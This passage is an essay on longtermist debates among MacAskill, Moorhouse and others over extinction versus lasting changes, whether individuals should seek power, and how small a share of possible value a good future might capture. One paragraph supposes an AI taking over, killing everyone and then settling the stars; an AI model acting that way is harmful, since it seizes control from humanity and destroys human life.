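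Another worry is that the effects of trying to improve the distant future will fade, whereas extinction is permanent. Hutchinson (2026), in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, finds it extremely hard to believe that people can predictably affect the world trillions of years from now except by preventing extinction. MacAskill and Assadi reply that other changes could last as long. AI systems could enforce a constitution indefinitely, and groups that settle star systems may be able to defend them against much stronger attackers. They think such permanent changes are at least as likely this century as extinction, and recommend working on any "grand challenge" that could change the future's expected value by at least a thousandth.

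Replying to Hutchinson, MacAskill estimated a less than 1 per cent chance of an event by 2100 that would prevent life from Earth from ever spreading to the stars, and a more than 50 per cent chance of one that meaningfully affects the long-term value of civilisation. The gap depends partly on definitions. If AI took over, killed everyone and then settled the stars, MacAskill would count this as a change in who guides the future rather than the end of it, while people who work to prevent such a takeover might call it extinction. His figures don't measure how much anyone could do about either kind of event.

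MacAskill also reported a survey from a February 2026 meeting, in which 16 respondents ranked where they would assign a highly capable person. They put the use of AI to concentrate human power first and biological risks fifth. Because the sample was small and probably self-selected, the survey is weak evidence even of what specialists think.

### Whether to seek power

If other people won't come to share your values, and only a narrow range of futures is very good by your standards, it may seem that you should get as much power as you can. John takes a view he admits is cynical, that attempts to change the future's direction are just long-term power grabs by people with particular values. MacAskill asked him whether he would prefer a 0.1 per cent chance of a universe he had optimised himself, with extinction otherwise, to a universe MacAskill had optimised. John replied that, depending on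 the facts, he might have to value his own judgement nonillions of times as much as MacAskill's (a nonillion is 10^30).

MacAskill and Moorhouse reject this strategy in Forethought's essay and explain why with a numerical example. They first imagine a world in which people's values don't converge. You have a billionth of all power, and the future is on track to achieve 10^-8 of the value it would have if you had all the power. Becoming a hundred times as powerful would raise that fraction to 10^-6, a gain of about one part in a million.

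They then imagine a world in which many humans, aliens and AIs would converge on the correct view. In that world, the chance of survival is 80 per cent and the average value after survival is 10 per cent. They think devoting your life to the issue could raise the chance of survival by more than one part in 100,000, or the average value by more than one part in a million, and that this would do more good than seeking power does in the other world.

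The numbers are roughly right if these increases are in percentage points. Raising survival from 80 to 80.001 per cent adds 10^-6, slightly more than the gain from power. Raising the average value from 10 to 10.0001 per cent adds 8 × 10^-7, slightly less than the gain from power. But making the future a millionth better than it would have been adds only 8 × 10^-8, less than a tenth of the gain from power.

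The example also leaves out how likely each world is. At John's estimate of 2.4 × 10^-6 for convergence, seeking power would do about 400,000 times as much expected good as the alternative. The argument should therefore persuade only people who think convergence has a substantial chance. For everyone else, MacAskill offers a reason that he and Moorhouse call more debatable. He thinks he would probably care much less about what happens on a cosmic scale in a world without convergence.

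The example also depends on limiting the increase in power to a factor of a hundred. It assumes that the future's value is ten times your share of power, so even a one in 10,000 chance of gaining a thousandth of all power would be worth 10^-6, as much as the certain hundredfold increase. Some politicians and founders of AI companies could reasonably think their chances are better than that. MacAskill and Moorhouse make an exception for people who could enormously multiply their power, but those are the people whose pursuit of power would be most dangerous to everyone else.

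A better objection to seeking power is that shares of power always add up to one. If everyone sought it, they would gain nothing on average, and their struggle could destroy the trust that trade requires.

### A small share of an enormous total

A future can be wonderful even if it captures only a tiny share of the possible value. On a linear view, one common-sense utopia captures at most 10^-22 of that value, so a future that captures 10^-20 is worth at least a hundred such utopias, equivalent to ten trillion people leading wonderfully happy lives. If the future captures 5 per cent, MacAskill's lower estimate, it would be worth at least 5 × 10^20 such utopias.

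Moorhouse warns that measuring futures as fractions of the best can make good ones sound barren. The joy, freedom and discovery in a future that captures a hundred-thousandth of the possible value would be real, and could far exceed all the good people have enjoyed so far. In his comments on John's essay, he adds that the hypothesis doesn't make the future any worse relative to today's world than we thought. It is good news in one sense, because it means the best futures are even better than we imagined, but it also means that a world that looks amazing could be far less valuable than it seems, for instance because people had ignored farmed animals.

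Sandberg's hope that people will keep finding greater values is a similar reply. Both replies assume the future is better than extinction, which a low share doesn't guarantee. Moorhouse says he and MacAskill left very bad futures out of the series to keep its argument focused, not because such futures are very unlikely or unimportant.

Another reader asked Moorhouse why anyone should aim at a narrow target that humanity will probably miss, instead of steadily improving society. Moorhouse replied that people shouldn't gamble everything on the best outcome, and that the plan with the highest expected value may not be the right one. He hopes that both aims recommend similar actions, such as preventing extreme concentrations of power. The reader pointed out that they can conflict, citing the philosopher Gerald Gaus on cases where the nearest improvement leads away from the ideal. For example,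 a permanent treaty that guaranteed every human a good life but banned unfamiliar kinds of mind would greatly improve on the present, yet a hedonist would think it ruled out nearly all of the future's potential value.
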